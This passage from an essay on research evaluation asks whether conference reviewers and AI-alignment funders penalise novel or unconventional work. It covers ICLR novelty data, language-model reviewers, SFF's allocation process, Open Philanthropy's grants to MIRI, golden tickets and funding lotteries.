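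This comparison measures how new a paper's topic is, not how original its ideas are. A paper on test-time scaling counts as new even if it is the hundredth variation on the same idea, and a radical idea about graph neural networks counts as old. The researchers also chose the new topics because many people had started working on them by 2026, which excluded any idea too strange to attract followers. Newer topics also did better in the NIH renewals, and in both cases reviewers may like recent topics but still distrust unusual ideas.

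Comparing papers with equal scores also cannot show whether reviewers mark unconventional papers down, because any such penalty is already in the scores.

### When reviewers rate novelty themselves

In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate the technical and empirical novelty of each paper. For each kind of novelty, Liu and Zhai took papers whose reviewers largely agreed and selected the 100 rated highest and the 100 rated lowest. ICLR's decision matched the paper's group, with high-novelty papers accepted and low-novelty papers rejected, in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. Their figures imply that ICLR accepted about one paper in each low-novelty group, compared with about 88 in the high group for technical novelty and 95 in the high group for empirical novelty.

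Reviewers don't reject papers for being what they consider novel, and a paper they all consider unoriginal has almost no chance of acceptance. But these extreme cases leave out papers whose novelty reviewers disputed. The group rated unoriginal could also include original papers that reviewers disliked.

### Borderline papers

The area chair's judgement matters more when reviewers do not settle whether a paper is accepted. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 borderline ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with equal scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than those with one. The gap was 3.4 points when an early online version made the authors identifiable and 0.2 points otherwise.

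If outsiders had faced a higher standard, their accepted papers should have been better than other accepted papers, by the same reasoning as in the patent test for NIH grants. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this on several measures, including citations and two kinds of novelty. They used novelty to compare groups of authors and did not test whether novel papers were less likely to be accepted. Their data could support such a test, because they include scores, decisions and novelty for many papers on both sides of the borderline.

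### How alignment papers fare

None of these studies set out to test whether conferences treat alignment papers differently, or whether unconventional alignment papers do worse than ordinary ones. The closest results concern neighbouring topics, and they do not form a clear pattern:

- Safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems to act without causing harm, ranked 9 percentile points higher on disruption than on review scores in Huang's data. This gap does not show that reviewers scored the papers unfairly.
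- "Societal/Fairness", a category that ICLR used only in 2024, was among the three most disadvantaged categories in the study by Xu and colleagues. They warn that its unclear definition may explain part of the result.
- Papers on stopping language models from making things up had an acceptance rate of 28.7% in 2026, almost the same as the conference average.

Conferences have accepted influential alignment work, such as the 2022 NeurIPS paper in which OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. Huang lists this technique among the few that have reshaped AI research. But the paper reported experiments on working models, which reviewers know how to assess. A theoretical paper about how a future system might hide its goals has no existing score to beat and may contain no experiments. A reviewer who used the shortcuts that Rogers and Augenstein describe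 would probably mark it down.

Researchers who expect conferences to penalise unconventional papers can publish elsewhere, such as on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Conference records would not include their work, so equal acceptance rates for alignment and other papers would not prove that reviewers treat unconventional alignment ideas fairly.

Researchers in natural language processing have created separate outlets for work that fits poorly at their main conferences. In 2020, the EMNLP conference started a second publication called *Findings*, which does not require papers to seem likely to have high impact. It accepted 15.5% of submissions, in addition to the 22.4% in the main programme. Rogers and Augenstein worry that reviewers will push unfashionable papers towards *Findings* and that employers will treat it as second-rate. They also point out that EMNLP itself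 began as an outlet for papers that reviewers at an older conference had rejected.

Researchers could use ICLR's public record to test directly whether reviewers mark down novel alignment papers. They could identify the alignment submissions, measure the novelty of the versions that reviewers saw, and ask experts who had not read the reviews to judge each paper's quality. They could then check whether novel papers received lower scores than familiar ones of equal quality, and whether this gap was larger in alignment than in other fields.

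### Can AI reviewers judge novelty?

Language models can already write reviews, but their judgements of novelty are unstable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ideas from ICLR 2026 submissions. The novel ideas came from highly rated, accepted papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel ones came from low-rated, rejected papers whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. The researchers gave the models only the abstracts, with the results removed.

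When the models judged one idea at a time, they scored between 61 and 81 out of 100 for accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Removing an instruction not to give credit for trivial contributions lowered Opus 4.6's score by 6.7 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 10.0. The models were even less stable when they had to pick the more novel of two ideas. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its choice for more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by more than 50 points.

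Giving the models related papers or more time to reason helped little. Stronger models released since then may be more accurate, but anyone who wants to use them as reviewers should check whether rewording changes their verdicts.

A model's novelty scores can also reflect a paper's quality rather than its novelty. Liu and Zhai compared several automatic systems with ICLR reviewers' novelty ratings. Only RAG-Novelty, in which a language model is given a paper's title and abstract alongside related work, came close to the reviewers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty. The researchers then replaced the related work with papers retrieved for a different submission, which should have made it much harder to assess novelty, but the correlation barely changed, at 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The system was apparently mostly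 separating papers that looked good from papers that looked bad, rather than measuring novelty.

Neither study tested whether AI reviewers mark unconventional papers down. If they do, the harm could be greater than with human reviewers, whose opinions vary. A conference that used one model with one prompt would apply the same mistaken judgement to every paper of a given kind. If other conferences used the same model, authors could not rely on getting a more sympathetic reviewer by resubmitting elsewhere.

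## Do alignment funders turn away unconventional agendas?

Authors can send a rejected paper to another conference, but alignment researchers have few funders to choose from. According to a comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, spent more than $70 million on AI safety in 2022, while the Long-Term Future Fund spent about $5 million. If the staff of a few funders all dislike an approach, the people working on it may find no money.

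Some researchers say alignment funders have turned away theoretical and unusual research agendas. The public record includes one very sceptical review and several generous grants to projects that seemed unlikely to succeed, but it contains almost nothing about rejected applications.

The dispute is more about how far proposals are from reviewers' expertise than about how novel they are. The usual example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. This agenda is more than ten years old, so a new proposal in it may not be very novel. But it is very different from the machine-learning experiments that most alignment researchers do, and few reviewers know it well.

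### Who decides

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, relies on programme staff to investigate applications, consult advisers if needed, and recommend grants. In the one alignment case it has described at length, two programme officers and the executive director reached a judgement together rather than averaging the reviewers' scores.

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants to individuals. In 2023, its managers said they scored each application from −5 to +5 and compared the average with a threshold, much like the old NIH paylines.

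Manifund, an online funding platform, gives people called regrantors a budget to spend as they see fit. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, one regrantor explains a $25,000 donation to a programme that brings researchers from other fields into alignment. The regrantor alone chose the amount, which was the minimum the project needed and left other donors time to consider the project's merits.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a competitive funding call that opened in 2025 with about £15 million from public and private backers. The project has an expert advisory board, so its process is closer to ordinary grant review than Manifund's is.

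The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises funders, mostly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. For its 2026 main round, SFF planned a main track with six evaluators, called recommenders, and two specialised tracks with three each. Any of the twelve could evaluate any eligible application.

| Funder | Who judges | Are scores averaged? | Can one enthusiast fund a project? |
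|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Programme staff, with advisers | No | Not usually alone |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Fund managers | Yes, as described in 2023 | Only by raising the average |
| Manifund regrantors | One person | No | Yes |
| SFF | Several recommenders | Only for a small part of the money | Yes, within limits |

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also go through an earlier stage. To be sure of a place in the round, they need a "Speculation Grant" from one of about 40 "Speculators", who have a combined budget of about $20 million. An applicant with an unusual project therefore needs to convince only one Speculator. Most applications without a grant never reached the recommenders, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

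### Two recommenders and a divisive project

According to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), each of its recommenders states how valuable it would be to give another dollar to each applicant. A computer then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time allocating money to the project that the recommender values most at that point. The recommenders discuss the results and can change their numbers until the last meeting ends.

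Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, can each direct $100,000, and three projects need $100,000 each. The table shows how much each recommender values a dollar given to each project, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Project | Ruth | Omar | Mean | Funded by panel mean | Funded by taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | No | Yes |
| Familiar A | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | Yes | Yes |
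| Familiar B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | Yes | No |

A panel that ranks projects by mean score funds the two familiar ones. When the recommenders take turns, Ruth spends all her money on the divisive project and Omar spends his on Familiar A. Omar's low opinion of the divisive project doesn't affect its funding unless he changes Ruth's mind.

The example exaggerates the contrast, because the value of another dollar usually falls as a project receives more money. If every value in the table falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the project has $100,000, taking turns gives the divisive project about $76,000 and allocating the money by the average values gives it about $62,000. The method matters more when money is short. With $60,000 to distribute instead of $200,000, the divisive project gets $30,000 from taking turns and about $9,000 from averaging.

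Tallinn also decides how far to defer to each recommender, so an enthusiast he does not trust can direct little money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its system favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". The clearest example in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company that received a recommendation for $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly opposed the grant.

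The 2025 round also included an artificial recommender that used the average of everyone's values. It directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total, or about 10%. In 2024 it directed $1.69 million of $19.01 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

In 2025, seven SFF awards, totaling about $1.67 million, went to people and groups who work mainly on mathematical theories of agents, including Wentworth. By this rough sorting, they got 9.6% of the money the artificial recommender directed and 4.3% of the rest. If averaging hurts unconventional agendas, the artificial recommender should have given them a smaller share than the human ones did. Several recommenders must have thought reasonably well of them, so these agendas were probably less divisive at SFF than their reputation suggests. The comparison covers only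 applicants who won something, and the recommenders SFF chooses may be unusually open to such work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that long specialised in agent foundations, looks more like the divisive project. Its recommended total was $1.607 million, mostly as a pledge to match other donations. Nearly all came from the three recommenders in the "Freedom" track, and none came from the artificial recommender. But two of the six main-track recommenders were senior figures at MIRI, who presumably could not fund it. The artificial recommender may also have given nothing because the Freedom track had already given as much as the average view supported. By 2025, MIRI had also shifted mainly to communications and policy work.

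### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI in 2016

MIRI's agenda has also received the most detailed public review of any unconventional alignment agenda. In 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and wanted to grow. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone clearly qualified to judge MIRI's research, since it did not always fall within an academic field. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. The fifth concerned computer systems that reason about computations like their own.

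Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei reviewed the papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their views.

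The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One paper was an exception, and its outside reviewer said few computer scientists could have written it. Another received very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy judged the work as a whole to be roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

Separately, most of the advisers did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

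Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, a third of the larger annual amount. It might have given nothing on the strength of the research alone, but it had other reasons:

- Its own assessment was uncertain, and MIRI would find it harder than most groups to get money from traditional funders.
- MIRI's unusual pessimism about standard safety methods added to the range of views in the field.
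- MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth when few others were paying attention to it.
- Its staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

The grant was still MIRI's largest up to that point, as MIRI (2016) announced.

### Why the grant grew

A year later, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about the research.

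Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a further grant of $2.65 million over two years, handled by a committee.

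Logical induction, which later changed the decision, had been one of the five results in the 2016 review, and MIRI thought it was more impressive than its older work. But MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential at the time, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, not the outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to find out whether additional hires would be useful. That is a reasonable question for a funder, but it doesn't address how good the agenda's best work is.

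### Did the reviewers penalise an unfamiliar agenda?

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, an unimpressed reviewer provided little evidence. Suppose a typical reviewer has an 80% chance of being unimpressed if the research is valuable and a 95% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts out undecided, at 50%, should fall only to

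0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46%

after hearing from one unimpressed reviewer. An impressed reviewer is much more informative and should raise the figure to 80%, because the chance of being impressed is 20% for valuable research and only 5% for the rest.

This seems to support Open Philanthropy's decision to give one good review so much weight, but weak evidence from many reviewers can add up. If twelve reviewers with these chances are independently unimpressed and a thirteenth is impressed, the figure falls to 34%. One enthusiast should outweigh a dozen sceptics only if that person is a better judge or the sceptics all lacked the same background. Open Philanthropy explained why it trusted the new reviewer's judgement, and it could justify a grant without thinking MIRI was *probably* right.

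There are some signs that intellectual distance from the research affected the judgements. Christiano, who had thought about related problems for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might have understood the case for the research better. This fits Li's finding that NIH reviewers who had cited an applicant were kinder and better informed, though Christiano is only one adviser. Open Philanthropy also said it intuitively favoured safety research closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning. That intuition may have been correct, but it put an agenda built on mathematical logic at a disadvantage.

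The case does not show that reviewers penalised novelty, because nobody reviewed an equally good but more familiar agenda in the same way. Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's unusual approach in its favour when deciding on the grant. If the reviewers were unfair to unfamiliar work, the programme staff made up for at least part of that unfairness.

### What MIRI later thought of the research

MIRI itself later lost confidence in its technical work. In MIRI (2024), the chief executive quotes Nate Soares's 2020 statement that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That push was an engineering-heavy programme, separate from the agenda that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016.

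In 2024, MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. According to MIRI, Soares and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would give significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI still praised the team for producing "some stellar work". Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, defended the team in the discussion of a fundraising post by MIRI (2025). Speaking for himself, he called it "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

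The advisers' doubt about relevance therefore looks fairly sound in hindsight. Deep learning produced today's most capable AI systems within ten years of the review, and MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations for a similar reason. But this doesn't show that a more conventional agenda would have been a better use of the money. MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research had gone far too slowly both at MIRI and elsewhere. Its leaders are also unusually pessimistic about AI, so they may have abandoned work that others would still consider worth funding.

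### The charge against funders

Critics say funders prefer research whose progress is easy to see. Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers work on problems where they can easily show results, rather than on the hardest ones. AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, calls its programme "neglected approaches" and argues that the field has explored only a small share of plausible ideas. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a regrantor reports a trend among large AI safety funders away from agent foundations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

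One advocate of theoretical work, replying to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, estimates that only 10 to 20 people have developed original ways to attack the alignment problem, and that many of them share similar assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, the whole group may get stuck, as physicists did when they spent decades looking for the ether. The writer wants more money to go to people developing their own approaches, whose work may seem odd to outsiders until the idea suddenly makes sense.

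The odd ideas remembered from the history of physics are, like Capecchi's, mostly ones that worked, so that history is a weak guide to funding. But the argument is still a reason to spread money across agendas that rest on different assumptions.

Wentworth also thinks that the typical researchers in a field, not the best ones, determine which work gains attention. A commenter on his 2023 post applies this to funding, and expects that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, people doing useless work would soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would then set the standards for later grants, and researchers with better ideas would have to disguise their work to get funded. Alignment has no test comparable to the clinical trials that show which cancer treatments work.

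Another commenter replied that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, a relatively small field, so it was far from the point where more money stops helping. The $100 billion example is a prediction about a budget much larger than those of today's funders, so it provides little evidence about whether they reject good theoretical proposals.

Open Philanthropy's main public reply to complaints about narrow funding is that it cannot support every worthwhile project. It has said it would set a higher bar for grants that might draw on the limited "bandwidth" of Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. It expected this to leave better opportunities for other funders. Open Philanthropy thus conceded that some good projects would go without its support, but it did not concede that those projects would be the unconventional ones.

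### Other reasons an agenda may go unfunded

A shortage of grant-makers could produce the same pattern without anyone disliking unusual ideas. A commenter on Wentworth's post reports that Open Philanthropy staff said they had too few qualified people to give money away quickly. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $239,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund's was $19,000. If both took the same time to evaluate, evaluators would give away more than twelve times as much money per hour with the larger grant. Another comment suggests that a well-known organisation may find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. A preference for large grants to known groups would tend to exclude new agendas, which often start with one person.

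Money has also been short at times. Wentworth wrote in July 2023, based mostly on conversations, that grant-makers used to have money left over after funding everyone they found promising, but that this had recently reversed. Several commenters traced the change to the late 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had encouraged many people to enter the field. There had been shortages before. According to *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy offered to add money to a $6 million call run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in 2015 because a number of promising proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded.

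A funding shortage hurts unconventional agendas more than others only if they rank lower to begin with. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) provides some evidence on this by simulating how the fund would have distributed another $15 million. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, would have received an additional $1.21 million, FAR AI, a safety research organisation, $610,000, and MIRI $160,000. Timaeus, which applies an abstract branch of statistics to how neural networks learn, would have received an additional $450,000, which is more than it got in the actual round. The budget therefore held back both conventional and less conventional groups.

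Low expected value is another explanation. It has the most support in the MIRI case, where both the funder's advisers and later MIRI's own leaders doubted that the work would succeed in time. It is harder to apply to agendas that nobody has reviewed in similar depth. It can also overlap with the critics' charge, because a funder may give an agenda a low expected value just because the agenda is hard to understand.

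Applications may also be weak or lack information a funder needs. MIRI adopted a policy of keeping research private by default because it feared speeding up dangerous AI. Sabien adds that MIRI wants the freedom to try many unusual projects without fully justifying each one, and that donors who want a specific, known product should give it less money. Even a valuable agenda can therefore give a careful donor little to assess. SFF also cannot fund independent researchers unless an established organisation agrees to receive the money for them.

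The experience of MIRI's former researchers shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Abram Demski, who co-wrote one of the papers in the 2016 review, asked readers to support him directly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. He had lost his job a little over a month earlier and had not yet secured a grant. Funders may have disliked his agenda, but a month is also a short time to get a grant. In its next round, SFF gave $244,000 across two awards to the Agent Foundations Field Network, a new organisation for this kind of work.

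### Money set aside for long shots

Several funders have sought out unconventional work. In 2023, Lightspeed Grants, another programme that Tallinn largely paid for, recommended $9.62 million in grants, much of it for individuals and small groups. SFF's announcement that year lists $493,000 for Orthogonal, a small organisation working on a mathematical approach to alignment. It also lists $269,200 for a project on the theory of cognition and $100,400 for one researcher's work on agent foundations. By Wentworth's account, Lightspeed received far more promising applications than it could fund, so a funder can be open to unusual work and still reject a lot of it.

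Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million across 21 research areas in its 2025 request for proposals on technical AI safety. Most of the areas involved experiments on existing models, but the list also included the theory of how training shapes what models learn, and new long-shot ideas for aligning superintelligence. Applicants could start with a 300-word summary, so proposing an unusual idea took less work. The UK's Alignment Project invited ideas from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, whose researchers might not have thought of applying to an AI safety fund.

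In 2026, SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with an estimated $2 million to $4 million each. It said these rounds were for projects that might not have found support in earlier ones. The self-enhancement round is relevant to alignment because one of its aims is to help people keep pace with AI by becoming more intelligent. Soares and Yudkowsky also favour enhancing human intelligence before anyone tries to align a superintelligent system, a very unusual position in the field.

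These programmes are good evidence that some funders will support unconventional agendas, but weaker evidence about how such agendas fare against others. A funder can invite long shots and still choose the safest proposals, and a list of unusual winners does not show how many unusual applicants were rejected.

### A direct test

Nobody appears to have compared funded and rejected alignment applications by novelty. Existing analyses cover only the successful applicants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), for example, sorts the 89 organisations that SFF recommended by the problem they work on. This can show how much money went to AI, but not whether theoretical projects were less likely to be funded than experimental ones.

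A direct test would need every application a funder received over several years, with its submitted text and decision date. For SFF, this includes applications that no Speculator supported. Without them, the test would miss any penalty applied before the recommenders became involved.

Researchers would then have to measure novelty against earlier alignment work, including the large share that appears on websites such as the Alignment Forum. If they compared applications only with journal articles, an old idea from the forum could look new. They should also measure how much each application differs from the work of the people judging it.

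Quality is the hardest part. Experts who do not know the funder's decision could rate each proposal, but they may have the same tastes as the funder. It would help to recruit some who know the unconventional agendas well and some who don't, and to report the two groups' ratings separately. The researchers should also adjust for:

- the size of the request
- whether the applicant had an organisation or was already known to the funder
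- how much money the funder had at the time

Without the last of these, a change in the budget could look like a change in taste.

A study of whether alignment funders turn away unconventional agendas would need a large sample. Suppose a funder supports 20% of familiar applications and 14% of equally good novel ones, about the same relative drop as the ERC study found for applicants with highly novel papers. Researchers would need roughly 610 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Open Philanthropy made only 53 AI safety grants in 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund made 135, so it could probably supply enough applications over several years. Pooling records from several funders would be faster.

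SFF's records could support a second kind of test with fewer applications, because each recommender states a value for individual projects. Researchers could check whether recommenders disagree more about novel projects, and whether those whose own work is closest to a project value it more. They could also rerun the allocation using averaged values, instead of having recommenders take turns, and see which projects would get less money. Recommenders can already share their own numbers if they protect applicants' privacy and the identity of colleagues who want to stay anonymous.

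## Which changes to review help novel work, and at what cost?

Some alignment funders let one enthusiastic evaluator back a project that others dislike, and a few science funders have tried the same. Other funders choose projects by lottery, let staff decide, or fund people for longer. With any of these changes, money for an unusual project has to come from another project. Very few funders have checked whether they ended up supporting more novel work.

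### Golden tickets in Denmark

Golden tickets let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest, and are meant to save proposals that would be rejected on their average score. The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used them since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, a programme for untested ideas in the technical and natural sciences.

Under the procedure described in Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, panel members score proposals without seeing the applicants' names or CVs. Each member also has one "decisive vote" for a proposal that they think deserves the highest priority. The foundation ranks the proposals using the scores and these votes, then checks that the leading applicants have the expertise to do the work. Panel members do not discuss the proposals with one another (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer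 Review*), so colleagues cannot talk a member out of a decisive vote. Under an earlier version of the rule, the foundation said its board needed strong arguments to reject an idea that a reviewer had flagged.

*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that 31% of the grants in one round came through golden tickets. The share that depended on the tickets could be lower, because reviewers may have used some of them on proposals that would have won anyway.

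The grants are fairly small, at about €266,000 over two years (Science|Business, *how letting researchers have fun pays*), which limits what the foundation loses if a lone enthusiast is wrong.

Researchers have studied the programme mainly by asking grant holders about it. Bloch, Utoft and colleagues (2026) used surveys and interviews to examine how grant holders saw the risk in their projects. An earlier interview study, *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023), found that scientists enjoyed these grants more than mainstream ones and felt less constrained by the conditions. Neither study compared the results of projects that won through a decisive vote with those of other projects, so they cannot show whether the votes picked good projects. Grant holders' enthusiasm may also come more from the freedom the money gave them than from how the panel chose them.

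Hiding applicants' names is meant to stop reviewers from relying on reputation. It may help newcomers, since about a third of the grants in a Villum pilot went to researchers under 40. But anonymity alone probably won't remove a novelty penalty, because reviewers in the medical-school experiment didn't know who the applicants were either and still gave the most novel proposals the lowest scores.

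### A simulation with rejected papers

A funder that can afford a few extra projects could choose them with golden tickets or take the next proposals on its ranked list. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared these options using 10,625 papers that ICLR, the machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. (The main analysis omits the 2020 round because reviewers could give only four different scores that year.) Many rejected papers appear elsewhere, so Wang could look up how often other researchers cited them.

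Nobody at ICLR had a golden ticket, so Wang had to guess from the scores which papers would have received one. The measure of a lone supporter was

support = (highest score − second-highest score) − the gap expected for that panel mean and number of reviewers.

Suppose three rejected papers have these scores:

| Paper | Scores | Panel mean | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 3 | 5.0 | 4 |
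| B | 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 | 1 |
| C | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 0 |

Paper A has a lone supporter, so it ranks first on this measure. A funder ranking by panel mean would choose C.

For each year, Wang selected a number of rejected papers equal to 10% of ICLR's acceptances, 686 papers in total. Wang then measured each paper's citation percentile, which is its rank among all submissions from the same year by citations after two years. The table compares each rule with picking the same number of rejected papers at random.

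| Rule for choosing extra papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest panel mean | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most divided scores | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers with the next-highest average panel scores outperformed those with only one supporter by 7.75 percentile points (interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing papers with only one supporter worked about as well as choosing by lottery.

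The highest single score seems useful in the table mainly because papers with one high score also tend to have a high mean. The advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the mean. A second test matched pairs of rejected papers by year, panel mean and number of reviewers. Only one paper in each pair had a score that met that year's estimated standard for acceptance. Among the 698 pairs with citation records, the papers that met it did 0.17 points better, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76.

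A likely reason is that a single score is noisy. Two ICLR reviews of the same paper agree so weakly that one very high score may reflect little more than a reviewer's taste or mood. About 62% of the rejected papers had at least one score that met the standard for acceptance, so having a lone supporter does little to single out a paper with hidden value.

### What the simulation could have missed

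Supporters of golden tickets hope to find a few exceptional projects, which an average can hide. Suppose one in every hundred papers chosen this way became the most cited of its year instead of an average one. The mean percentile would rise by only about half a point (50/100). Wang treated results less than five points apart as practically equal, so the analysis would have missed a benefit of this size, even though a funder might value it highly.

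Two years is also too short a time to wait for citations, since highly novel papers tend to pull ahead only from the fourth year. Wang repeated the comparison with three years of citations, which is still too short, and choosing the papers with the next-best mean scores still gave better results. If lone supporters tend to back novel papers, their choices may look better after ten years. Wang did not measure novelty, so the data cannot show whether lone supporters favor it. I doubt they do, since novel work did not divide reviewers more than familiar work in earlier studies.

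A real ticket might also carry more information than a high score. An ICLR reviewer can give high scores to several papers, whereas a Villum reviewer has one vote and will probably save it for a proposal they feel strongly about. Reviewers may also have changed the scores after discussion, which could have removed some of the early enthusiasm that a ticket would have captured.

Finally, Wang could not verify a citation record for 30% of the rejected papers, or for 45% of those from 2023. Wang filled these gaps under three assumptions, and accepting the papers with the next-best mean scores remained clearly ahead. But without any assumptions, the range of possible results is too wide to rule out that the papers without records include the overlooked breakthroughs.

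The result is fairly good evidence that a lone high score does not predict citations in the first few years, but much weaker evidence about golden tickets in grant review. A Swiss dataset suggests that grant reviewers would often have a use for a ticket, since 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. Nobody has followed what happened to those projects.

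The US National Science Foundation (NSF) may provide better evidence. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, and the agency's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year proposes trials across the foundation. Wang notes that the proposed trials include no evaluation of outcomes. To learn whether tickets work, NSF would need to record which proposals were funded only because of a ticket and compare them with proposals that the panel ranked just below the funding cutoff.

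### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove weak proposals, and the funder then picks winners at random from the rest. The philosopher Shahar Avin argued for this in a 2019 paper, *Mavericks and lotteries*. Reviewers have to judge an idea by what their field already believes, which is a poor guide when the idea departs from those beliefs. A lottery gives an unusual proposal that passes the first review the same chance as any other in the draw.

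The argument depends on reviewers being better at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones. Boudreau found some support for this in his review of field experiments.

But a lottery can only remove bias from the part of the decision it replaces. The table uses the earlier example of a funder that supports 10% of applications, where reviewers take half a standard deviation off the score of one novel proposal of typical quality. It assumes that the scores have a reliability of 0.50, similar to the lowest among the four Norwegian funders. It shows how the proposal fares and how the average quality of everything the funder supports changes.

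| Who enters the draw | Chance for the novel proposal | Average quality of funded projects, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the top 10% win) | 3.7% | 1.2 |
| Top 20% | 4.5% | 1.0 |
| Top 50% | 6.2% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 10.0% | 0 |

An equally good familiar proposal has a 10% chance of being funded in every row. A draw among the top 20% barely helps the novel proposal, because most of its disadvantage comes from the scoring that decides which proposals enter the draw. A draw among the top half helps more, but it also halves the average quality of the funded projects. That loss of quality would be smaller if the scores were noisier, or if reviewers could hardly tell the proposals in the top half apart.

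Funders differ in how many proposals they enter into a lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first government funder to draw lots when it began doing so for its Explorer Grants in 2013, according to Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. These small grants are for potentially transformative research, and every proposal that passes the reviewers' check enters the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots more sparingly. Heyard and colleagues, who reanalysed its proposal scores in 2022, found that the ranking near the funding line was too uncertain to justify a sharp cut-off, and proposed drawing lots only within that uncertain band. This does little harm to quality, but it can do little for a proposal that reviewers have marked down heavily.

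### Do lotteries bring in novel work?

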